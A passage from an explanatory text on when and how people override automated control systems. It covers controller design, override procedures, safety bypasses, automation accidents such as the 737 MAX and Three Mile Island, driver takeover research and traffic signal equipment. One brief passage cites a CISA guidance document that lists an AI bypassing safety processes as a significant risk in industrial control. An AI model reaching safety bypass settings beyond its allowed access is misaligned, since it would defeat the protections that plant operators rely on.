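opening (%) = 2 × (target level − actual level, in cm) + memory

The memory grows while the level is below the target, so the valve eventually opens far enough. Suppose the level is 5 cm low and the memory is 30, which gives an opening of 40%. An operator switches to manual and holds the valve at 20% for an hour during a repair. If the memory grows to 80 in that time and the level is again 5 cm low when the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps from 20% to 90%.

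Engineers prevent the jump by making the controller adjust its memory while the operator is in charge, a method called bumpless transfer. With the valve 20% open and an error of 5 cm, the controller sets its memory to 20 − 10 = 10, so its first command is 20%, the same as the operator's last one. A similar problem can arise if a separate device caps the valve at 50% and the controller's calculation doesn't account for the cap. The memory keeps growing, and the valve may stay at the cap long after the level has recovered.

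The clocks at the crossing, by contrast, should keep running during an override. Suppose B has been red for 30 seconds when a police officer takes over and holds A green for five minutes. If the clock stops during that time, the controller resumes at 30 seconds and may leave B red for another 90 before reaching the limit. If the clock keeps running, the controller starts the change to B as soon as the officer hands back control. Designers therefore have to decide whether each value the controller stores should freeze, keep running or follow the operator.

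### Is there enough time?

An override can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the system to respond < time to harm

For example, a tank with 30 cubic metres free overflows after 15 minutes if inflow exceeds outflow by 2 cubic metres a minute. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice the rising level, 5 to find out that the controller is wrong and 1 to order the inlet valve to close. The valve then takes 2 minutes to close. The whole override takes 11 minutes, which leaves 4 minutes before the tank would have overflowed.

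At a surplus of 3 cubic metres a minute, the tank overflows after 10 minutes, and the same override comes one minute too late. The largest surplus this operator can handle is 30 / 11, or about 2.7 cubic metres a minute.

A display that showed inflow and outflow side by side might help. If it cut the diagnosis from 5 minutes to 3, the operator would have one minute to spare at the higher surplus. But response times vary. Even at 2 cubic metres a minute, an operator who is busy with another alarm and takes 8 minutes to notice instead of 3 will need 16 minutes and have only 15. Designers should therefore use the slow times from drills rather than the averages.

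At the higher surplus of 3 cubic metres a minute, the plant needs an automatic safety layer, such as a separate level switch that closes the inlet when 8 cubic metres remain free. At most 6 more can enter while the valve closes, so at least 2 stay free. At 2 cubic metres a minute, the operator's command closes the valve before the level reaches the switch. The operator can therefore handle slow faults without a needless automatic shutdown, while the switch handles fast ones. ISO likewise allows emergency stops to add to safeguards and other safety functions, but not to replace them.

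### What a procedure has to settle

An operator with enough time can still lose it by asking for permission. At the lower surplus, a five-minute wait for a manager to answer the phone would use up the 4 minutes in hand and let the tank overflow. A written procedure can settle this and the other questions beforehand:

| Question | Possible answer for the tank |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | The operator on shift, without asking anyone |
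| On what evidence? | The level is rising and inflow exceeds outflow on the display |
| Into which fallback state? | Inlet closed, outlet pump running |
| What goes into the log? | Time, name, reason, level, flows and the controller's last command |
| Who restores automation? | The shift supervisor, after a technician has found the cause |
| How do people practise? | A timed drill every three months, including the return to automatic |

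The right amount of evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Let H be the cost of failing to override when the controller is wrong, C the cost of overriding when it is right, and p the probability that it is wrong. Overriding is the better choice if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

If an overflow costs €49,000 and an unnecessary closure costs €1,000, the operator should close the inlet as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 2%, so the procedure for this tank should not require proof of a fault. The threshold would be much higher if closing the inlet also cut off a hospital's water, and the procedure might then specify a different fallback state, such as a half-open inlet.

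Restoring automation should require stronger evidence than overriding it, since there is usually no hurry. For example, a tank's level may look normal only because the operator closed the inlet. If nobody has found the fault, the tank will start filling again as soon as the controller takes over.

### Bypassing a protection system

Protection systems also need overrides. A technician replacing the tank's level switch has to keep it from closing the inlet during the work, which engineers call a bypass. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, quotes the bypass requirements in the second edition of IEC 61511. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. Keys or passwords, together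 with management controls, must prevent unauthorised use.

For the tank, the other measures could be partly closing the inlet, to keep the surplus to 2 cubic metres a minute, and having a person whose only task is to watch the level. The operator would then have at least the 4 spare minutes calculated above. If the inlet were not restricted, nothing would protect the tank from a surplus of 3 cubic metres a minute.

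Short bypasses can add up to more risk than a safety target allows. The reactor shutdown in the discussion of integrity levels may fail in at most one of 500 demands, which is equivalent to being unavailable for 17.5 hours a year. If technicians bypass it for eight hours every month, it is unavailable for 96 hours, or 1.1% of the year. The bypasses alone would then make the chance of failure more than five times the permitted level, unless other measures protected the reactor during them. This assumes that dangerous pressures are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which may well be false if technicians bypass the shutdown during start-ups.

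The first edition of the standard (IEC, 2003) required plants to install bypasses so that alarms and the manual shutdown still work. It also restricted "forcing", in which an engineer makes the protection computer read a fixed value whatever the sensor measures. Forcing could not be part of an operating procedure, and doing it while the system was in service required access security and an announcement or alarm. A forced value is dangerous because it looks like a normal reading. If an engineer forces the level to "half full" and forgets to remove the forced value, the protection system will never act on the real level.

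Elliott argues for software that records who set each bypass and when, because wired key switches leave no record. He is a marketing director at Schneider Electric, which sells this kind of software, but a record would help at a change of shift. He also recommends software that blocks the removal of a bypass while the measurement is in the range that would trigger a shutdown. This avoids a needless shutdown if the sensor is faulty, but if the reading is correct, it keeps the protection off when the plant needs it. The operator should first compare the reading with another instrument.

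A learned controller should not have any access to the bypass settings. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other partners, lists bypassing safety processes among the significant risks of AI in industrial control.

### Wording the instructions

Procedures also have to be easy to understand under pressure. Some industries use a controlled language, which is ordinary language with rules that restrict vocabulary and grammar. Researchers from the University of Toulouse and the French power company EDF tested ten such rules on 55 nuclear engineers and 34 people without nuclear knowledge (Martel, Arguel and colleagues, 2026, *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*).

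Researchers rewrote 20 instructions from nuclear documents, each according to one of the rules. They then made matching pairs of cooking instructions with the same sentence structures, so that knowing about reactors would not help. Participants memorised three digits, read an instruction, judged a statement about it and recalled the digits. Holding the digits in mind used part of their memory and made it harder to guess the instruction's meaning from experience.

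Three rules improved accuracy for both groups and both subjects: avoid negatives, write quantities as numerals, and use "X or more" or "X or less" for limits. Using explicit "if" and "otherwise" helped everyone with the cooking instructions but didn't help the engineers with the nuclear ones. Martel and colleagues think the engineers already knew what the unclear nuclear instructions had to mean. A plant that asks only its most experienced staff to review a procedure could therefore miss wording that would mislead a newcomer, or possibly an expert who is tired or in a hurry.

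An instruction for the tank might read, "Do not restore automatic control unless the level is not above two metres." Rewritten to follow these four rules, it becomes "If the level is 2 m or less, you may restore automatic control. Otherwise, stay in manual."

Limiting sentences to 25 words, as is often advised, made no significant difference. Putting the condition first made none either, and neither did repeating a noun instead of using a pronoun, although the researchers suspect their test sentences for pronouns were weak. They tested single sentences, not whole procedures. Only 48 of the 89 participants completed the part with the rules on numerals and "X or more", and the paper gives significance levels and effect sizes but not the shares of correct answers. We can't tell from the paper how many mistakes a plant would avoid.

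### A right to override for residents

The procedures so far give the override to the people who run the system. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, would extend it to city officials and a civic board with community representatives. The proposal covers electricity, public buildings and traffic signals:

| Level | Who decides | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
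| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2 | Designated city official | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service pass a limit | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board | Harm is serious, lasting or built into the system | 30 days |

Any resident can request an override, but only these people can order one. They may choose only fallback states that engineers have already tested, and each override leads to a public notice, a log and a report. The time condition applies here too. A board that needs a week to meet is too slow to deal with an overflowing tank, but it can respond to months of unfairly long waits at a pedestrian crossing. The proposal sets time limits and reviews but does not specify who decides that automation is safe to restore.

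One of the triggers compares how much two groups suffer. For power cuts, it is

D = (energy cut ÷ demand, for protected customers) / (energy cut ÷ demand, for everyone else)

A value of 1 means both groups lose the same share of their electricity. Mushkani gives 1.2 as an example limit and leaves each city to set its own.

In the first simulation, a shortage forces a power company to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day. Customers with medical or accessibility needs account for about a quarter of demand, judging by the published ratios, but the original controller gives them 65% of the cuts, so D is 5.61. The fallback state rotates the cuts and caps the protected group's share, which lowers D to 0.69. The total stays the same by design, so the cuts to everyone else more than double, from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours. The size of the improvement is weak evidence about real grids, because the original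 controller's cost weights put the protected group at a disadvantage.

Mushkani also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps D within the limit at every step, D stays within it over the whole period. This is true only if the two groups' demands stay in proportion. Suppose that in one hour protected customers want 30 megawatt-hours and everyone else wants 10, and the company cuts half of each. In the next hour the demands are reversed and there are no cuts. Both groups lose the same share in each hour, but over the two hours protected customers lose 15 of 40 megawatt-hours and everyone else loses 5 of 40, so D is 3. A city that adopted the idea would have to calculate D over the whole period.

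In the second simulation, older people use a community centre until 10 p.m., but the heating turns down at 8. When staff report that the building is occupied, the override keeps it warm. This removes two hours of discomfort and increases energy use by 77 kilowatt-hours, or 1.1%.

The third uses a grid of 16 junctions. If pedestrians near sensitive sites wait too long or buses run too irregularly, the lights switch to a fixed-time plan with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses:

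| | Original controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The pedestrian figure is hard to reconcile with the fallback's specification, which limits a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds. People who arrive at random times would wait at most 30 seconds on average. The simulation may have added up waits at several crossings or left out the limit, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

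All the data are synthetic, and a program applies the fallback as soon as a measure passes its limit, with no human decision. The results therefore compare one control policy with another. They cannot show whether an engineer would notice the problem, whether an official would dare to act, or whether the board would agree before the harm was done. If the fallback does better all day, the city should probably change the original controller instead of overriding it repeatedly. Mushkani acknowledges that people might use overrides strategically, for example to get more green time for their own street.

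The proposal includes trials in which the controller calculates commands without carrying them out, and exercises in which residents and operators rehearse an override. Mushkani consulted city staff and community groups, who helped test the escalation rules in such exercises, but the paper reports no measurements of how quickly or how well they made decisions.

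## Why do people override too late, wrongly or not at all?

Even with a well-designed override and a clear procedure, an operator may act too late, do the wrong thing or do nothing. The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants in which Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder.

### How automation makes the operator's job harder

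The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest is mostly watching the controller and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People acquire and keep all three by controlling the process themselves.
5. The controller now does that work, so the operator gradually loses what a takeover requires.

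Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when it is already behaving abnormally. She also noted that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, which an operator responding to a sudden fault can't do.

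A later experiment supports part of the argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Physical skills may therefore last longer than Bainbridge feared, while the thinking that goes with them fades.

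Operators also find it hard to keep watching a controller. In experiments that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

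Reliable controllers make this worse. If a controller fails once in 2,000 shifts, an operator who works 220 shifts a year will see a failure about once every nine years on average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, argues that safety specialists tend to respond to these problems by treating variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had made a related point about procedures. They can't cover every possible fault, so plants that train operators to follow instructions also rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a fault.

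### Losing track, trusting too much and confusing modes

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next. A controller can reduce an operator's awareness by compensating for a fault and so hiding it. For example, if a tank develops a slowly growing leak, the valve controller opens the inlet from 30% to 60% and then to 95%, which keeps the level on target. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. A display of the valve position, or an alarm when it drifts, would reveal the leak much earlier.

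Automation bias can keep people from acting even when the evidence is in front of them. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these participants missed it more often than those without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The Straits Times mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

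People can also trust a controller too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched to manual control. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the aid added to their work.

Mode confusion occurs when a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the controller is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots might have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered "33" while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At typical approach speeds, that is nearly four times as steep. Airbus later changed the display to show four digits for vertical speed.

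Car drivers have similar problems. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study of a Tesla, found signs of mode errors, complacency and over-trust. In the interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described accidentally switching off the automation while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. The car treats a light turn of the wheel as proof of attention and a stronger one as an override. A driver who doesn't notice that they have overridden the automation may think the car is still steering.

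### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to a presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

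A pilot therefore had to undo each movement completely. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot brings it back 1.5. After three rounds, the stabiliser is 3 degrees further nose-down, although the pilot has responded every time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops automatic trim, but Boeing had disabled that override whenever MCAS was active.

SINTEF also reports that neither the flight manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that design errors and missing information contributed to the first accident. The investigators accepted that the assumptions about pilots had followed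 industry guidelines but found them wrong.

The day before that accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. Both crews first responded after about eight seconds. The earlier crew then needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times the assumed four seconds, to work out what was happening and stop MCAS. They stopped it with two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* adds that the captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

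After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The aircraft's log did not record that the crew had needed the cut-out switches, so the next crew didn't know. On 29 October 2018, that crew tried to counter MCAS without using the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing then sent airlines instructions on how to respond, but regulators did not require formal training. The instructions noted that pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the forces on the control column before moving the switches to cut-out, but did not present this as essential.

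On 10 March 2019 the same function activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots corrected only part of the nose-down movement and used the cut-out switches after two activations. This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected their own electric trim and left the stabiliser in the wrong position. They had only a hand-operated wheel, and they couldn't correct the trim with it because the aircraft was flying too fast, with its engines still at take-off power. They restored electric power to try again, and MCAS forced the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

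The earlier Lion Air crew could safely try restoring power to the trim motor because they could switch it off again and trim by hand, but the same action was fatal for the Ethiopian crew. An instruction to "use the cut-out switches" is not enough on its own, because the switches stop the wrong commands without undoing their effects.

Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots contributed to this accident. The Ethiopian report called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed only Boeing. The NTSB replied that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months earlier, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's BEA (2023) agreed that MCAS contributed, but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated.

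Even if NTSB is right about the procedures, its work helps explain why pilots might not follow them in time. One faulty sensor triggered a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, as well as the stabiliser movement. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement without these other alerts. NTSB found that the US certification guidance allowed assumptions about how pilots would respond without clearly explaining how to account for several alerts at once.

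### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators wrongly overrode the automatic system. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a nuclear reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether an electrical signal was holding the valve open, so when the signal stopped and the lamp went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

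About two minutes after the accident began, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. Their training had stressed that they must never let the tank fill completely, so within minutes they shut off one pump and throttled the flow from the other. But the reactor was losing water, and steam forming in the cooling circuit was pushing up the level in the tank.

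At Three Mile Island, nobody closed the backup valve for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a similar stuck valve, at much lower power, but the lesson didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

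The operators needed better evidence for stopping the pumps, and more skill at operating them would not have helped. Regulators later let operators reduce the emergency flow only if the water was far enough below its boiling point at the current pressure. This test detects steam, whereas the water level in the pressuriser had misled the operators.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided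 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller was working alone at two workstations, and technicians had switched off part of his warning system for maintenance. He couldn't see the instructions TCAS had given the pilots. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic controllers' instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, so the crew had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS.

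Either instruction might have worked if both crews had followed the same source. A pilot can't discover in half a minute which source the other crew has chosen, so the rule has to exist beforehand. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A near miss between two Japan Airlines aircraft had already revealed this conflict in January 2001.

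### How quickly do drivers take over?

Drivers are the largest group of non-specialist operators, and they are easier to test than reactor operators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

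The longest average takeover time, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The result shows that people use extra time when they have it, so the average doesn't measure how long they need. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly. Only five of the 129 studies they reviewed used a real car.

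A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand the traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and expressed the time a car should allow as

time budget = takeover time + buffer

A driver's time budget for taking over consists of the takeover time, which ends with the first deliberate input, and a buffer, which is the time left to steer or brake safely. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Many experiments allow only 7. By the 8.65-second estimate, the 10 seconds in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping are enough for an average driver, but a driver who takes 5 seconds to respond would need 11 with the same buffer. The estimate is rough because the studies used different traffic situations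 and definitions of a good takeover.

Liang and colleagues stress that some drivers take much longer than average to respond, so a time budget based on the average is too short for many people. If the budget is very long, though, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm. They propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable buffer, but the relationship between the two still needs testing.

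### Looking at the danger without acting

In these takeover experiments, the car usually asks the driver to act, but in many cars on the road the driver has to notice the need without being prompted. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this unprompted case at Volvo with drivers on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed the responses of 76 of those drivers in more detail.

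Each participant supervised a car for 30 minutes as it followed another at up to 70 km/h. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back secretly controlled it. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag about 60 metres (3 seconds) ahead. Participants could have glimpsed the object earlier, about 11 seconds before reaching it. Their car neither braked nor warned them.

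Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, some without touching the wheel. The researchers had told all 76 drivers that the car might not react to objects in the lane, and 60 had received detailed classroom training. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation. They rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers, but the late reactions on video also fit the explanation that they trusted the car to act.

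*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between seeing and acting in a driving simulator. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later when the car was steering and controlling its speed, which left less time before a collision, but the study found no consistent delay in their first look at the hazards. Most drivers acted before the hazard developed when they drove manually, but waited for it to develop when the automation was on.

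### Which remedies work?

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which gives the best estimate of what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
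| Closed eyes instead of staying alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower |

Practice therefore has a large effect, even after a single takeover, but the second takeover often came within the same session, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts. The figures for sound, vibration and closed eyes come from five or fewer studies each. A faster response also helps only if it is correct.

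Instructions alone did much less at Volvo, where more than a quarter of the drivers crashed despite having learned about the car's limits. After 30 minutes in which the car has done everything right, a driver can remember a warning about objects in the lane and still expect the car to stop for one. Experiencing a failure might change that expectation, but Bainbridge warned against making a working controller fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. A simulator can let operators experience failures without making the real controller less reliable.

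She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Casner's experiment supports including diagnosis and planning in such drills, since pilots had more trouble with these than with the controls. The experiment did not test whether regular drills prevent the loss of skill.

According to Victor and colleagues, attention reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The reminders did not solve the problem, though, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded to the object. Monitoring may still prevent other accidents, because drivers' habits change over time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers of one car model looked at or picked up their phones more with adaptive cruise control than without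 it, and that the difference grew as they got used to the system.

Explanations can make over-trust worse. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions with advice from an AI system. When the system explained its advice, they were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Showing people a model's workings had a similar drawback in the pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

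Changing the controller can remove the need for a fast response. After the accidents, Boeing redesigned MCAS to act only if two sensors agree and only once for each faulty signal, and limited its command so that the pilot can overcome it by pulling on the column. A slow or incomplete correction no longer leads to another nose-down command. For failures that leave only seconds to respond, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

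### Would readable logic have helped?

The drivers at Volvo had no time to read anything, and they already knew the relevant rule, that the car might not stop for an object. They would have learned nothing more from a perfectly readable control policy. But such a policy could have helped an engineer see beforehand that the car would neither brake nor warn the driver, which is a reason to add a warning.

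Before the Überlingen collision, aviation experts could already read the TCAS specification, but it described only how the system behaved. Reviewers needed to examine it together with the pilots' manuals and the controllers' procedures. One sentence telling the crews whether to obey TCAS or the controller would have been more useful to them than the whole specification.

The 737 MAX offers the strongest case for readable logic, provided that people read it before the flight. A simplified version of the original rule is short:

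```
If the flaps are up, the autopilot is off
and one sensor shows that the nose is too high:
    move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees
    if the pilot corrects this, wait 5 seconds and check again
```

An airline's technical pilot could have asked what happens if that one sensor is wrong. A crew that had practised with this rule might have recognised the repeated movements sooner. But the rule doesn't cover how hard the trim wheel is to turn at high speed, which the Ethiopian crew would have had to learn from a procedure or a simulator.

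The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to intervene. The rule for the emergency pumps was simple, but reading it would not have told them why the water level was rising. Tracing the wiring of the valve's indicator lamp would have been more useful, because it would have shown a technician that the lamp followed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

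## How are road and railway signals audited and overridden?

The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet is a separate device that measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so unlike the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, it does not rely on the controller's commands. A technician can check the monitor and most other parts of the cabinet without reading the controller's program.

### Inside a signal cabinet

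The metal cabinet beside a junction contains the controller, the conflict monitor, the detector electronics and the switches that power the lamps. Cabinets differ between countries, and this describes common practice in the United States.

The controller runs a timing plan, which sets the cycle length, each phase's share of the cycle, and the offset (how long after a neighbouring junction the cycle starts). A schedule switches between plans during the day, for example at the start of rush hour. Minimum green times, yellow times and the short periods when every light is red are separate settings that apply under every plan.

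Other settings determine which phases may have green together. A four-way junction with eight phases has 28 possible pairs. In the usual layout, which Ault and colleagues also use, only eight of those pairs are safe, so the equipment has to prevent the other 20. The controller stores the list of safe pairs, and the conflict monitor has its own copy, traditionally on a card with a soldered wire for each pair.

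Suppose a welded contact keeps A's green lamp lit at the crossing while the controller turns B green. The monitor detects both voltages and, within about half a second, switches the lamps from the controller to a separate flasher. The lights then flash until somebody resets the monitor at the cabinet. Many monitors do the same if a yellow is too short or an approach has no lamp lit.

The monitor would not react if B waited for an hour, because green on A alone is never a conflict. A town that wants the 120-second limit needs a separate timer for it, and a successful test of the monitor does not show that this timer works.

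The cabinet has a small outer door for police officers, which opens with a different key. The door usually covers one switch that turns the lamps off, one that makes them flash, and one that hands control to a push button. Each press of the button moves the controller to the next phase, but the controller still times the yellow and all-red periods, so the button does not work if the controller's program has frozen. The flash switch should still work because it operates through relays.

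Many cabinets have preemption for emergency vehicles. The vehicle sends a coded light or radio signal, and the controller ends the current green, completes the changeover and holds a green for the vehicle until it has passed. US rules allow the controller to shorten a walk signal for this, but not a yellow. In a survey by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025), 91% of state highway districts and 62% of local agencies with traffic signals used some form of preemption or priority, most often for emergency vehicles and near railway crossings.

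A technician can check most of this on site:

| Part | Check |
|---|---|
| Timing plan | Compare the settings with the approved timing sheet, then time several cycles with a stopwatch |
| Detectors | Watch each detector's indicator while a car drives over it |
| Conflict monitor | Compare its card with the approved list of safe pairs, and swap in a monitor that has passed a bench test |
| Flashing lights | Turn the police switch and look at the lamps on every approach |
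| Preemption | Trigger it with a test transmitter and time the wait for green |
| Adaptive program | Check that the green times stay within their limits |

The last check is weaker than the others. An adaptive program often runs on a central computer that uses data from many junctions, so the technician can see which green time it chose but usually not why.

### How SCOOT and SCATS change the timings

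SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney, are the best-known adaptive systems. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (Stevanovic, 2010), a survey of 45 agencies for the US National Academies, found that each accounted for about a third of the agencies' adaptive systems.

SCOOT normally uses detectors far upstream of the lights to predict when cars will join the queue. A few seconds before each planned change of phase, it compares the predicted results of changing up to four seconds earlier, on time, or up to four seconds later. It makes similar small adjustments to the offsets once a cycle and to the cycle length every few minutes.

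The small steps help an operator who doesn't know the prediction model. If A's green is due to end 50 seconds into the cycle, it will end between 46 and 54 seconds. But small steps add up, so a faulty detector can shift the timings a long way in half an hour without any single change looking odd.

SCATS normally has its detectors at the stop line. After each green, it calculates how much of the green the traffic used:

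share used = (green − (empty time − cars × normal gap)) / green

The empty time is the total time with no car over the detector, and the normal gap is the empty time between two cars in a moving queue. Suppose a 30-second green serves 10 cars, the detector is empty for 16 seconds and the normal gap is one second. Normal gaps account for 10 of the empty seconds, so the other 6 were wasted and the traffic used 24 of the 30 seconds, or 80% of the green. SCATS uses these shares to lengthen or shorten the cycle and to divide it between the phases.

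An engineer can repeat this calculation if the log contains the car count and the empty time. If a stuck detector reports a car all the time, the empty time and the count are both zero, so the share used is 30 / 30, or 100%. Unless the system recognises the fault, it will treat an empty road as full and may give it more green.

### Can outsiders work out an unpublished rule?

A bus company or a neighbouring town may have no access to the formulas. Abohariri, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inferring Traffic Control Policies with Supervised Learning* that suppliers and road authorities may keep a signal system's objective secret, for example to protect intellectual property. A bus company then can't predict how a change in bus priority will affect its timetable.

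The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a computer model could learn a rule from the controller's decisions. They did not use SCOOT or SCATS. They ran max-pressure control in a simulator, so they knew the right answer, and recorded which phase it chose at each change. Then they trained six types of model to predict the choice from the number of vehicles on each lane. These are some of the shares of correct predictions:

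| Test | Logistic regression | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junction, familiar traffic levels | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| One junction, much lighter traffic | 74% | 75% | 30% |
| Five junctions, familiar traffic levels | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Five junctions, much heavier traffic | 98% | 94% | 39% |

Logistic regression had an advantage in this test because, like max-pressure control, it gives each phase a weighted sum of the vehicle counts and picks the highest. It might do much worse at copying SCOOT, whose choices depend on predictions and on its earlier timings. The decision tree is the easiest of the three to trace by hand, but it was the worst copy, probably because each of its tests uses only one measurement, as in VIPER's trees.

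In a second experiment, Abohariri and colleagues added each lane's average speed, queue length and detector occupancy to the models' inputs, then ranked the measurements by their influence on the models. Vehicle counts came first, as they should, because max-pressure uses nothing else. But the ranking did not fully reflect the max-pressure rule, which gives a vehicle the same weight on either side of the lights. For the five junctions, logistic regression gave the most influential lanes beyond the lights a value of about 4.3 and those before the lights about 3.3.

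This kind of copy could help a bus company ask better questions, but it would be poor evidence that a controller is safe, because a copy that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong whenever there is an ambulance.

### Why agencies switched adaptive systems off

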